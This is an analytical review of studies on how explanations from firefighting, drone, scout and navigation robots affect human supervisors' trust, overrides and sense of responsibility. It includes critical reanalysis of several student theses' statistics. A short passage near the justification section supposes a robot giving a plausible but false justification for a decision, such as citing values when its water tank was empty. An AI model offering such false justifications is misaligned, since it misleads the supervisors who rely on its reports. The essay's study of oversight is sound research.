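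Verhagen's dissertation states the claim more cautiously in some places than in others. The summary says the findings "suggest" greater moral responsibility, and one passage on the research's contributions mentions only that people disagreed and took over more often. But the closing list of lessons says that responsible teamwork "requires agents to explain potential consequences of decisions". One experiment in which people overrode a robot more often cannot show that such explanations are required, especially since it found no effect on the researchers' own measure of control.

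These interpretations would not be hard to test against each other. The researchers could compare how responsible people in each group held themselves. Another group could see only the benefits of each option, which would provide useful information without the frightening part. The choices people made after taking over would also help. If they mostly avoided risks to firefighters, caution would be the more likely explanation. If they made the same choice as the robot would have, they may have mainly wanted a human to make it.

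### Explanations that could not mislead

The people who wrote the consequences had also programmed the simulation, so they knew that iron sometimes fell when the robot put out the fire first and that the fire sometimes grew when it evacuated people first. The feature contributions were also reliable, because they came directly from the formula that determined the robot's behaviour. A supervisor could therefore trust either explanation without being misled about the simulation or the robot.

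A robot in a real fire would have to predict the consequences itself, from incomplete information about a building it may never have entered. It might leave out the worst outcome or warn of one that cannot happen. The experiment gives some reason to worry about such errors, because the lists influenced what people did, while the mathematically exact chart made little difference. If a robot failed to mention that iron could block the exit, fighting the fire first would look safer than it was, and a supervisor who relied on the list might leave the decision with the robot when they should have taken over.

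## Text, images and contrasts: student experiments with the firefighting robot

Five bachelor's students at TU Delft completed experiments with a simulated robot in June 2024, a year before Verhagen and colleagues published their larger experiment with 72 participants and a similar robot. Each student changed one feature of the robot's explanations, for example by putting a chart into words or hiding it behind a button. Tielman and Verhagen supervised all five theses, none of which went through journal review. Only one student reported a statistically significant effect, a rise in capacity trust, and that student used an unsuitable test.

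The simulated building again had 14 offices, and the same four kinds of decision came up. A robot called Brutus searched for 11 victims and handed over every decision with a predicted moral sensitivity above 4.1. Each thesis compared 20 people who saw the standard explanation with 20 who saw a changed one. Most participants were students in their late teens or early twenties.

After the task, participants filled in the same trust questionnaire as in the 2025 study. They also rated eight statements about their satisfaction with the explanations, from 1 to 5. The software logged the disagreement rate, the share of the robot's allocations that a participant changed. This rate measures disagreement about who should decide, so a participant who took over a decision and then did what Brutus would have done still counted as disagreeing.

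### One message in six versions

The three people in the burning office can illustrate what the supervisors saw. With fast smoke and an unknown fire source, the score is 4.86, so Brutus asks the supervisor to decide. Adapted from the students' templates, the standard message would be roughly:

> I have found three mildly injured people in burning office 9. Should we put out the fire first or evacuate them first? The predicted moral sensitivity (4.86) is above my threshold, so please decide. You can take your time or give the decision to me.

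A bar chart below the message showed how much each feature contributed to the score. All five students used this version as their baseline, so even the comparison groups received an explanation of the score.

Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, kept the chart and added a contrastive explanation. The program searched for the smallest change in the facts that would move the score to the other side of the threshold. For the office fire, one such change is a known fire source, which would lower the score to 3.13:

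> Fire source: known (instead of unknown)

Participants saw the changed facts but not what the robot would have decided based on them. The contrast was also between the robot deciding and the human deciding, so it helped supervisors understand why Brutus had asked them to decide but gave them no reason to prefer evacuating to extinguishing.

Pietroianu (2024), in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, replaced the chart with text that contained the same information. If we invent some figures for the average case, the text might be:

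> The average sensitivity is 2.75. The fast smoke raises it by 1.11, the unknown fire source by 0.69 and the number of victims by 0.31.

Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, tested global explanations, which describe how the robot behaves in general rather than how it assessed one situation. Pandeva tried out the possible combinations of facts in the robot's formulas and counted how often the score was above the threshold. Each message ended with a rule based on these counts:

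> With several victims, fast smoke and an unknown fire source, the sensitivity is above the threshold in 100% of cases.

Some of the rules must have been confusing. When Brutus found a critically injured victim far from the fire source in a very hot building, it could report that it was handing over the decision because the score was above the threshold, and that this happens in 30.77% of such cases. The rule left out the time to collapse, which separated these cases from the rest.

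Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human*, made the message and the chart simpler as the same kind of decision came up again. The idea was that supervisors need less detail as they gain experience. For the choice between rescuing people and fighting the fire, the message shrank from 67 words to 17. The shortest version for the office fire would be something like:

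> Extinguish or evacuate? Decision needed (sensitivity 4.86). Take your time or delegate.

Participants reached this last stage only after six decisions of the same kind. Pietroianu's figures imply that a session involved about 13 to 15 decisions across four kinds, so many participants may never have reached this stage.

In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrilă (2024) hid the chart until the participant pressed a button labelled "Extra info". How often participants pressed it did not differ by background and was only weakly related to their trust in the robot.

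### The results, and a baseline group that the students shared

The table gives the averages and p-values that the students published. Every p-value compares a changed version with the baseline.

| Version | People | Capacity trust (0–7) | Moral trust (0–7) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: message and chart | 20 | 5.38 | 5.05 or 5.32 | 3.89 | 6.0% |
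| Contrast added (Wu) | 20 | 5.82 (p = 0.029) | 5.39 (p = 0.55) | 3.59 (p = 0.97) | 1.6% (p = 0.092) |
| Text instead of chart (Pietroianu) | 20 | 5.89 (no test) | 5.73 (no test) | 4.08 (no test) | 8% (no test) |
| Simpler with repetition (Ibanez) | 20 | 5.53 (p = 0.68) | 5.73 (p = 0.75) | 3.82 (p = 0.73) | 2.9% (p = 0.25) |
| General rule (Pandeva) | 20 | p = 0.42 | p = 0.32 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.33 |
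| Chart on request (Negrilă) | 20 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The table has only one baseline row because the students appear to have shared a baseline group. Pietroianu explains that the people who saw the chart took part first because other studies would also use their data. Wu, Pietroianu and Ibanez report nearly the same baseline averages for capacity trust, satisfaction and disagreement. Pandeva's baseline group has the same gender mix and the same mix of gaming experience as Pietroianu's. If Negrilă also used these 20 people, the five experiments involved 120 people, although their reported samples add up to 200.

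Wu and Ibanez both write that they assigned participants to groups at random, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline group that took part first. Because the theses share this group, their results also do not independently confirm one another. Capacity trust was higher than the baseline in all three theses that give averages, even though Wu added information, Ibanez removed some and Pietroianu changed only the format. It seems more likely that the baseline group happened to give slightly low ratings than that all three changes helped, though both are possible.

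The two figures for moral trust in the baseline group come from different ways of scoring one person, who had apparently answered "does not fit" to all the moral words. Wu and Pietroianu seem to have counted this as zero, while Ibanez left the person out. Ibanez's choice is better, because someone who thinks "sincere" is the wrong kind of word for a program isn't calling it insincere. With Ibanez's figure, the gain in moral trust shrinks from 0.68 points to about 0.42 for text, and from 0.34 to less than 0.1 for contrasts.

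### What the contrasts changed

Wu concludes that contrastive explanations significantly increased capacity trust, but the published figures suggest that Wu used a test meant for paired measurements, such as one person's ratings before and after a change. The usual rank test for separate groups gives a statistic of about 200 when two groups of 20 are alike. In that test, Wu's statistic of 11 for disagreement would mean that the groups barely overlapped, which is inconsistent with the reported p-value of 0.092. The numbers fit the paired test, which would have matched each person in one group with an unrelated person in the other.

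A t-test calculated from the averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.06 for capacity trust. This is only a rough check, because Wu found that the data did not meet the test's assumptions. Wu had predicted an increase, so it would be defensible to test only for an increase, which gives about 0.03. The contrast group had also been, if anything, slightly less willing to trust technology before the experiment, which supports the result.

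The drop in satisfaction with the explanations deserves as much attention as the rise in trust in the robot, because the evidence for each is about equally strong. The published p-value for satisfaction is 0.97 because the test was only for a rise. A test for a change in either direction gives about 0.06.

Wu suggests that participants were less satisfied because they understood the robot's decisions better and disliked them. If so, we would expect them to override the robot more often, but they did so less. Some participants complained that messages arrived too slowly, and two disliked the inconsistent capital letters in the chat. These faults presumably affected the baseline group too, so they can't easily explain the difference in satisfaction. A likelier reason is that the contrast was incomplete. Supervisors who read "fire source: known" had to work out for themselves that the robot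 would then have made the decision. Wu proposes including the robot's alternative decision in future, though this could give people too much to read or influence their choice.

### Text against a chart

Pietroianu concludes that textual explanations can improve supervision and trust, but did not test any outcome for statistical significance. A calculation from the published averages gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03 for the difference in capacity trust, which is slightly stronger evidence than Wu's. The differences in satisfaction and disagreement could easily be due to chance.

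The two groups differed, however. Fourteen of the 20 people who read the text had a university degree, compared with three of the 20 who saw the chart. The text group was also more willing to trust technology before the task (4.08 against 3.80 out of 5, p = 0.0498). People who trust machines in general will probably rate this robot higher, whatever format its explanations take. Pietroianu acknowledges the problem and considered using a regression to adjust for it, but did not have time.

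Even if the effect is real, the reason for it is unclear. Pietroianu suggests that text helps people grasp the nuances of the robot's reasoning, but the two versions contained the same information by design. The text may have been easier to read than a chart of contributions to a score, especially for people who were already following the robot's messages in a chat window. The health professional in the triage study who wanted pictures instead of text may also have preferred whatever took less effort to read.

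### Why most changes made no detectable difference

Negrilă suggests that the visual explanations may have lost some of their effect by overloading participants with information. The triage study gives this some support, because busy professionals there skipped explanations. But if the chart had overloaded Negrilă's participants, hiding it should have made them more satisfied, and Negrilă detected no difference. Shortening the messages did not raise satisfaction either (3.82 in Ibanez's changed version, 3.89 in the baseline). The complaints about slow messages also suggest that at least some participants had time to spare. Overload remains a guess, because none of the students reports measuring workload.

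Several of the students also point out that trust and satisfaction were already high at baseline. This may have created a ceiling effect, where ratings are so close to the maximum that a better explanation cannot raise them by much.

A ceiling effect is a more plausible explanation for moral trust than for the other ratings. At least half of the baseline group rated moral trust at about 6 or more out of 7, and some gave it a 7. For capacity trust, the average was 5.38 and the highest individual score was 6.50, so even the most trusting participant could have gone higher. Satisfaction could also have risen by more than a point. A ceiling cannot hide a fall in ratings, so if an explanation had made people suspicious of the robot, the effect would still have shown up.

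The disagreement rate has the opposite problem. The median number of overrides in the baseline group was zero, so at least 11 of the 20 people never overrode the robot. An explanation that made these people even more willing to leave the robot alone could not have lowered their score.

Ibanez and Pandeva both suspect that the standard explanation was too informative for a fair comparison. Ibanez proposes removing the feature contributions from this baseline. But Verhagen and colleagues used a baseline without them in 2025 and still detected no effect on trust.

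Pandeva suggests, more convincingly, that ratings were high because the robot behaved well, which was also true in the 2025 experiment. Explanations may matter more when something has gone wrong. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study with 38 participants in a firefighting game, an explanation helped trust recover after the robot had refused to help. Brutus's supervisors had no comparable reason to want an explanation.

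The sensitivity threshold may also have limited what the experiments could show. Negrilă recommends a higher one, which could "allow more decisions". But Brutus hands a decision to the supervisor only if it scores above the threshold, so raising it would leave supervisors with fewer decisions to make and more robot decisions to object to. If the problem was that participants had too few decisions of their own, the threshold should have been lower. They would then have needed the explanations to make those decisions as well as to check on the robot.

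### Understanding or deference

Participants overrode the robot less often with contrasts and slightly more often with text, and both students interpret their own result favourably. Wu suggests that people disagreed less because they understood the robot better. Pietroianu argues that people who intervened more were more involved and less inclined to accept the robot's decisions passively. Either could be right about their own participants, but the override rate cannot show whether an explanation helped if both a rise and a fall are treated as improvements.

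These interpretations rest on very few overrides. The 20 people in the baseline group made 16 in total, and the 20 people who read the text made 22. Wu's disagreement rate implies about four or five in the contrast group. At most nine people made all the overrides in the baseline group, so a few participants who liked to intervene could have produced the difference.

If contrasts did reduce overrides, they may have done so by improving understanding. A supervisor who sees that knowing the fire's source would have changed whether the robot or the supervisor decided can infer that the robot involves a human when it is uncertain. That policy is sensible, so the supervisor has less reason to interfere. But the contrasts may instead have impressed supervisors, who then checked the robot less. Wu's findings of higher capacity trust, fewer overrides and lower satisfaction fit the second possibility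 slightly better, because people who had understood more would probably have liked the explanations more.

The content of the explanation might matter too. The contrasts concerned the robot's rule for dividing the work and did not mention what might happen to the victims. In the 2025 experiment, lists of such consequences led people to intervene more. Explaining only why the score is below the threshold gives a supervisor reasons only to leave the decision with the robot.

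To distinguish deference from understanding, researchers would need a robot that sometimes breaks its own rule, for example by making the decision about the three people in the burning office itself despite the score of 4.86. A supervisor who understood the threshold would notice and take over, whereas one who merely trusted the robot would probably let it continue. Better understanding should reduce unnecessary overrides and increase necessary ones, while deference should reduce both. Researchers could also ask supervisors who would decide if the smoke were spreading slowly.

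## Who feels responsible and who is blamed: drone supervisors and outside judges

Supervisors in the firefighting experiments could always take a decision away from the robot, though many never did. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a support system narrows their options, in the extreme case to a single action. They did not vary explanations, but their results bear on what explanations can achieve, because a supervisor who can't change the robot's decision is in much the same position as a participant with one option, however good the explanation.

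### Ten critical situations and one certain crash

The 274 participants, recruited online with no drone experience required, monitored a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos, with icons showing the drone's status. When something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, a sound signalled that they had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

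A simulated AI system let one group choose from all six actions. For the other groups, it greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was available in each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, even those that looked plausible, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience a failure. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and "I could have prevented the drone from crashing".

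People who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause it, and they gave lower ratings for knowledge (whether they understood why the drone crashed and could have foreseen it). Faas and colleagues detected no difference in felt responsibility among people with two, four or six actions.

They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers together and produces a statistic, H, that grows as the groups' ranks move apart. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups:

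Share = H / (N − 1)

For felt responsibility this is 98.87 / 273, or about 0.36. The same calculation for the other measures shows how uneven the effects were:

| Measure | H | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Own part in causing it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Own knowledge | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| Correct decisions in the first nine rounds | 128.88 | 47% |
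| Decision time | 28.79 | 11% |

The group with one action also decided faster and more accurately. The higher accuracy is to be expected, since they could go wrong only by rejecting the right answer or running out of time. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six, even though the system had removed four wrong ones. Perhaps few people would have chosen those four anyway. The support therefore improved the results only when it left people no choice between actions, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

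It is less clear whether people with only one available action assigned the AI system the responsibility they did not feel themselves. Faas and colleagues write in the abstract that judgements of the system and its developer did not change between the groups, but in the results section they report a significant difference in the system's rating between the groups with one and six actions. Participants held the system and its developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that people treated the AI as a moral agent, but that goes too far. Participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", and someone could agree with it in the same way they would agree that faulty brakes were responsible for a car crash.

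### Token choices

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The last round complicates this conclusion, because the questionnaire asked about a crash in that round that no available action would have prevented. People with six actions felt more responsible for the crash than people with one, but they weren't, since neither group could have prevented it.

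They had no way of knowing that. Some actions had worked in the earlier rounds and others hadn't, so it was natural to assume that they had picked the wrong one again. Seeming to have a choice was enough to make people feel responsible for that last crash.

This makes the researchers' own warning more pressing. They worry that designers will be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which give the supervisor something to click but no way to prevent harm. They consider such oversight neither effective nor morally responsible, and think it should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act. They believe their results support this, because people offered only one action could reject it but hardly ever did, and felt less responsible. But those people could tell that their choice was a token one, whereas people offered six actions in the last round did not notice that theirs was a well-disguised token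 choice too.

Suppose a firefighting robot asks its supervisor whether to put out the fire or evacuate people first, when its water tank is empty and the exit is blocked. If the people die, the supervisor will probably believe that the other option would have saved them, though neither would have.

All the groups in the experiment saw the same kinds of videos, status icons and warnings, yet the people with one option felt far less responsible. Information alone did not sustain their sense of responsibility once they had no real choice. But these people also felt less informed, perhaps because they had no reason to study the icons, so their lack of choice may not fully explain the difference. To separate the effects of choice and knowledge, researchers would have to make sure that people with one option understood the situation as well as everyone else did.

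Still, the result fits the triage and rescue studies. Health professionals felt least responsible when they could only watch, and explanations made no detectable difference to how much control rescue leaders felt.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI

How responsible a supervisor feels does not determine whether other people blame them. After a death, an inquiry, the press and the victim's family are likely to judge the supervisor. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, that compared the responsibility people accept with the responsibility they assign to others.

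The participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the text didn't suggest which member was at fault. Some participants imagined that they were an employee on the team, while others judged an employee who was a stranger. They then divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers put more of it on that employee.

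| Experiment and mistake | People | Employee judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified financial data | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
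| 4: discrimination | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4: discrimination | | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. (For the falsified data, one passage gives an average of 65.6 instead of 64.6, but only the lower figure fits the published effect size.)

In every comparison, people assigned the human more responsibility when the other team member was an AI than when it was another human. The seriousness of the mistake made no detectable difference. People assigned themselves about nine points less than they assigned a stranger in the same position, whether their partner was a human or an AI. If this carries over to robots, outsiders will probably assign a supervisor a little more responsibility than the supervisor considers fair.

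Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In their view, people see an AI as acting within limits set by others, so they assume that the human was the one who could question or override a decision. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for 5.33 points of the 12.15-point effect, or about 44%. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy instead of manipulating it, and participants rated it after dividing the responsibility. Some may have rated the human as more autonomous because they had just held the human responsible.

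People also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the falsified-data case, the standard deviation was 22.7 with an AI in the team and only 10.8 with two employees. Presumably, most people split the responsibility about evenly between two humans but disagreed widely about what an AI can be responsible for.

Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the correct answer, because the text gave no reason to blame either member. That is right for two employees but much more doubtful for an employee and a program, because on most philosophical accounts a program cannot be morally responsible for anything. The employee is then the only one of the two who could be to blame. But the fault may instead lie with whoever built the system or decided to use it, and the slider didn't let participants blame the developer or the bank.

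Other research suggests that this omission matters. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick asked people about harm caused by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more when the human user was less involved in the harm. They also blamed people who drove or fought themselves more than people who left the driving or fighting to a machine.

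This result may be compatible with the bank experiments, where the presence of an AI increased the human's share, because the comparisons differ. McManus and colleagues compared someone who does the harm in person with someone who leaves the task to a machine. Nyilasy and colleagues kept the employee's task the same and changed only the partner. Both results could hold for a fire. People might blame a drone's supervisor less than a firefighter who personally left a victim behind, but more than a supervisor whose human colleague did so.

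The bank experiments were not preregistered, and all participants judged an imaginary case. None of them saw an explanation from the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that explainability might change how much discretion people think the human had, but they leave this for later research.

### Blame for the robot and blame for the people around it

An older experiment, *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), did vary whether a robot explained its behaviour, as well as how autonomous it was. Kim and Hinds ran it after observing a delivery robot in a hospital. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

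One possible reason is that people who see a robot behave oddly suspect that somebody gave it a wrong command. If a delivery robot stops in a corridor and reports that a trolley is in its way, people have no reason to suspect the nurse. An explanation such as "I stopped because the stairs had collapsed" could protect a fire supervisor from the same suspicion, but "I stopped because I was waiting for a decision" would make the supervisor look responsible for the delay.

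People may blame a robot more without blaming its supervisor less. In the three experiments of *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed machines more for accidents when the description called them "autonomous robots", and they blamed a more sophisticated military robot more for a civilian's death. Yet they blamed the humans responsible for safe operation about as much whether the harm involved a robot or a machine. A slider that divides blame between a human and an AI can't show this pattern, because every point given to one is taken from the other.

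People may even blame a robot that only gives advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated how much blame a human or robot adviser deserved for a recommendation in a moral dilemma. When the advice was to act, average blame was 4.16 for robots and 3.30 for humans. When it was to do nothing, the averages were 5.26 and 3.39. The evidence that robots received more blame overall was very strong, but the test of whether the gap depended on the advice was inconclusive. People may therefore still blame a robot when its supervisor makes the final decision, particularly if the robot has already recommended a course of action.

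In all this research, robots either explain themselves or don't. After a death, people also want to know whether the decision was right, which would require a different kind of answer from the robot.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation tells people why the robot did something, while a justification tells them why it was right. Suppose that the more autonomous firefighting robot has brought the three people out of the burning office first, and the fire has meanwhile destroyed the rest of the floor. Asked about its decision, the robot could give this explanation:

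> I brought the people out first because the smoke was spreading fast and I had not found the source of the fire.

Or it could give this justification:

> I brought the people out first because their lives matter more than the building, and the smoke could have killed them while I fought the fire.

The explanation names the facts that led to the decision. A critic can accept all of it and still think that the robot should have fought the fire. The justification claims that the decision served a value, so it gives the critic a moral claim to dispute. For instance, if there were also people in the other offices, the critic might reply that protecting lives required putting out the fire.

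By this standard, none of the added explanations in the firefighting experiments was a full justification. The lists of consequences came closest, but they did not rank the outcomes, so the supervisor had to decide whether a firefighter's safety outweighed a victim's chance of survival.

The difference affects how people judge a robot. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that had to violate one norm to uphold another. Justifications softened people's moral disapproval and restored their trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

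Human critics do something similar with each other. A relative of someone who died on another floor might never accept the robot's decision, but could still see that it was meant to save lives and wasn't a malfunction. The explanation about smoke and the fire source helps them see this only if they already know why those facts should matter.

How a robot expresses its reasons also matters. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), people rated a robot that answered questions about its conduct, such as why it had not left a shop with all the goods. They found the researchers' own version easier to understand than two comparison versions. The version also affected how much people trusted the robot to obey norms "in a principled way" (p = 0.005), although the new version's advantage over one of the alternatives was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

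A justification can also backfire if it doesn't suit a robot. Vonasch describes an experiment, unrelated to moral decisions, in which a human or a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars. Each justified the offer by claiming to have already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible when it came from the robot, and the less plausible they found it, the less they trusted the robot and the less willing they were to accept the offer. People would probably also trust a rescue robot less if it claimed it could not bear to leave the victims behind.

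The larger danger is a plausible but false justification. The firefighting robots' formulas contain no rule that lives matter more than buildings. If such a robot had evacuated the office first because its water tank was empty, it could still produce the justification above, and people would probably trust it more as a result, which would be overtrust. A supervisor needs the explanation to check that the decision depended on the smoke and the unknown source, and the justification to judge whether those were good reasons to leave the fire burning.

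Milder criticism of the robot does not necessarily help its supervisor. A supervisor who approved the evacuation might also be criticized less, because outsiders would see a good reason for it. But if the supervisor had overridden the robot and the people had died, the justification in the robot's log would make the override look worse. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), blame for the developer of an AI system depended more on how fair people found its decision, while blame for the user depended more on how much harm they saw. A good justification can make a decision seem fairer but does not reduce the harm, so it may help the robot's developers more than its supervisor.

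## Trust in search and navigation robots that explain themselves

A plausible justification can lead people to trust a robot that may not deserve it, and it is hard to tell whether the trust is deserved when the robot makes moral decisions. Robots that only search buildings or navigate are easier to judge, because if one reports that a room is empty, somebody can go in and look. Researchers have used these robots to test whether explanations help people rely on a robot when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Some studies recorded what people did as well as how they rated the robot.

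### A scout with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an early experiment of this kind, which paired people recruited online with a simulated scout robot. Each pair searched eight buildings in a foreign town on each of three missions. The robot scanned each building with a weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off, but participants who met danger without it died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

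About half of the 140 participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one whose camera could not detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. About one in six of its assessments was wrong.

Both robots came in three versions. One gave only its assessment, another added its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and another reported what each sensor had picked up. The program generated these messages from its model of the town, whereas in earlier studies, people had written the explanations by hand. The model, a partially observable Markov decision process, assigns a probability to each thing the robot cannot observe directly, such as gunmen in a café. It updates these probabilities with every sensor reading and picks the action with the best expected result.

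With the reliable robot, the explanations made no detectable difference to anything. With the faulty one, they made a large difference:

| Faulty robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

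Both explanations improved every result significantly except the share of advice followed, which did not change detectably.

The trust ratings look worrying, because explanations raised trust in a broken robot almost to the level of trust in a perfect one (6.18 to 6.57, depending on the version). People with explanations also followed the broken robot at least as often as people without them. But the share of advice followed mixes good advice with bad, and the published averages allow a rough separation. Let g be the share of right advice that people followed and b the share of wrong advice that they followed. If one sixth of the advice was wrong, then

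Advice followed = (5/6)·g + (1/6)·b

Correct decisions = (5/6)·g + (1/6)·(1 − b)

since people decide correctly when they follow good advice or reject bad advice. Solving for the group without explanations gives g ≈ 78% and b ≈ 57%. For the group that saw the robot's confidence, g ≈ 96% and b ≈ 28%, and for the group that saw sensor readings, g ≈ 91% and b ≈ 34%. These figures are approximate, because teams that had to start again met some buildings more than once, which may have changed the proportion of wrong advice.

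If they are roughly right, the explanations led people to follow more of the good advice and only about half as much of the bad, as designers hope. This doesn't show in the overall rate because the two changes partly cancelled out. The higher trust ratings then look less like overtrust. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because its explanations made it more useful.

The explanations could help because they were different when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed the gunmen but the microphone picked up hostile talk, the sensor report showed the conflict and the robot's confidence fell. A participant could therefore adopt a rule, such as putting on the gear whenever confidence was below 75%. A participant couldn't base such a rule on an explanation that reads the same for right and wrong advice, however clear it is.

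People can overestimate how well they understand a robot even when its explanation is useful. Those who saw only a percentage rated their understanding of the robot's decisions about as high as those who saw the sensor readings (5.51 and 5.71 out of 7). But the percentage included no information about the camera, so people who saw only that could not have told a technician what to repair.

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) also links better explanations from a faulty scout to better decisions. Its experiment is similar enough that some of the participants may be the same, so it adds little independent support.

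### Leaving a robot unattended

The scout's partner had nothing to do but wait for its verdict. Many real supervisors have their own work, and continuing with it is one sign that they trust a robot. A robot's neglect tolerance is its capacity to keep working acceptably without human attention. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, used this idea to measure trust without asking people about it.

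Sixty people played the video game Snake on a laptop while a small physical robot drove across a map about a metre wide on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Each person supervised three runs of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot made no error in one run, an early error in another and a late error in the third.

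All participants heard which squares to report, and half also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. This explanation is very limited because it covers the robot's aim but not its route.

Rosenthal and Carter used people's play in the game to gauge their attention, instead of timing how long they looked away from the robot. They took two 20-second periods from each run, one around each point where an error could occur, and recorded how often people pressed a key in the game, how quickly, and how often their snake died. More key presses and fewer deaths suggested that a player was attending to the game and leaving the robot alone.

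On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer snakes, but by the third map the difference had gone. The researchers conclude that the explanation made up for the robot's novelty until everyone was used to it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The effect of the explanation varied with the map (p = 0.045 for key presses and p = 0.014 for deaths), but there was no overall effect and no significant difference on any single map. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so something about the last map may have removed the difference.

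After a run with an error, people rated the robot as less dependable and trusted it less, and they also played more slowly around the time of the error. Explanations affected their behaviour too, but had no overall effect on the questionnaire ratings. Rosenthal and Carter infer that questionnaires miss small changes in trust. They may be right, but key presses measure attention, which can change for reasons other than trust. For example, someone who knows what the robot is trying to do may find it less interesting to watch.

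It is also unclear whether the robot was reliable enough to be left alone, since it entered the forbidden squares in two of its three runs. The extra attention to the game seems to have done no harm here, because people with and without the explanation reported errors about equally fast, but it could do harm on a longer or harder task.

The explanation did affect answers to one questionnaire item. People who had heard that the robot was supposed to avoid the comets, and then saw it enter one, were more inclined to say it was malfunctioning than people who saw a run without errors. Those who saw an error but had heard no explanation fell in between. Even a minimal explanation can help a supervisor recognise a failure, because it states what the robot was meant to do.

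Behaviour may also predict how people will treat a robot better than a questionnaire does. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed three experiments in which robots gave advice. Whether people followed the first recommendation predicted their later compliance better than a 12-item questionnaire on how trusting they were in general. In one experiment, people who scored as more trusting followed the robot less. The questionnaire was at a disadvantage because its designers wrote it for online shopping and people filled it in before meeting the robot. The result does not show that ratings of a particular robot are useless. Predicting how often people will follow a robot also does not establish how often they should.

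### TEAMS: a robot that proposes where to go next

Fire crews' remote-controlled robots are hard to steer through smoke. The firefighters Verhagen consulted for the dissertation wanted more autonomous navigation above all, but they also wanted to keep explicit control. The result was TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), in which the robot proposes destinations and the operator chooses among them.

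The operator looks at the camera picture and a map that the robot builds as it moves, and marks any victims, doors and obstacles. The program scores how attractive each nearby spot is, using 22 rules based on the firefighters' knowledge. For example, a spot is very attractive if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to both a door and a victim. The rules use fuzzy logic, which uses graded categories such as "low" and "medium" instead of sharp cut-offs. The operator picks one of the three best spots, and the robot drives there by itself. To explain its proposals, the program shows the scores on the map, along with a chart that compares the three best spots with the three worst on features such as travel time and clutter.

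Verhagen compared TEAMS with joystick driving on a small wheeled robot. Boxes served as walls, waste bins with sad faces served as victims, and a blurred camera picture imitated smoke. Because of hardware problems, only four people used both systems, for up to 15 minutes each. Another 26 people without firefighting expertise watched screen recordings.

| | Joystick | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| **Four users (medians)** | | |
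| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |
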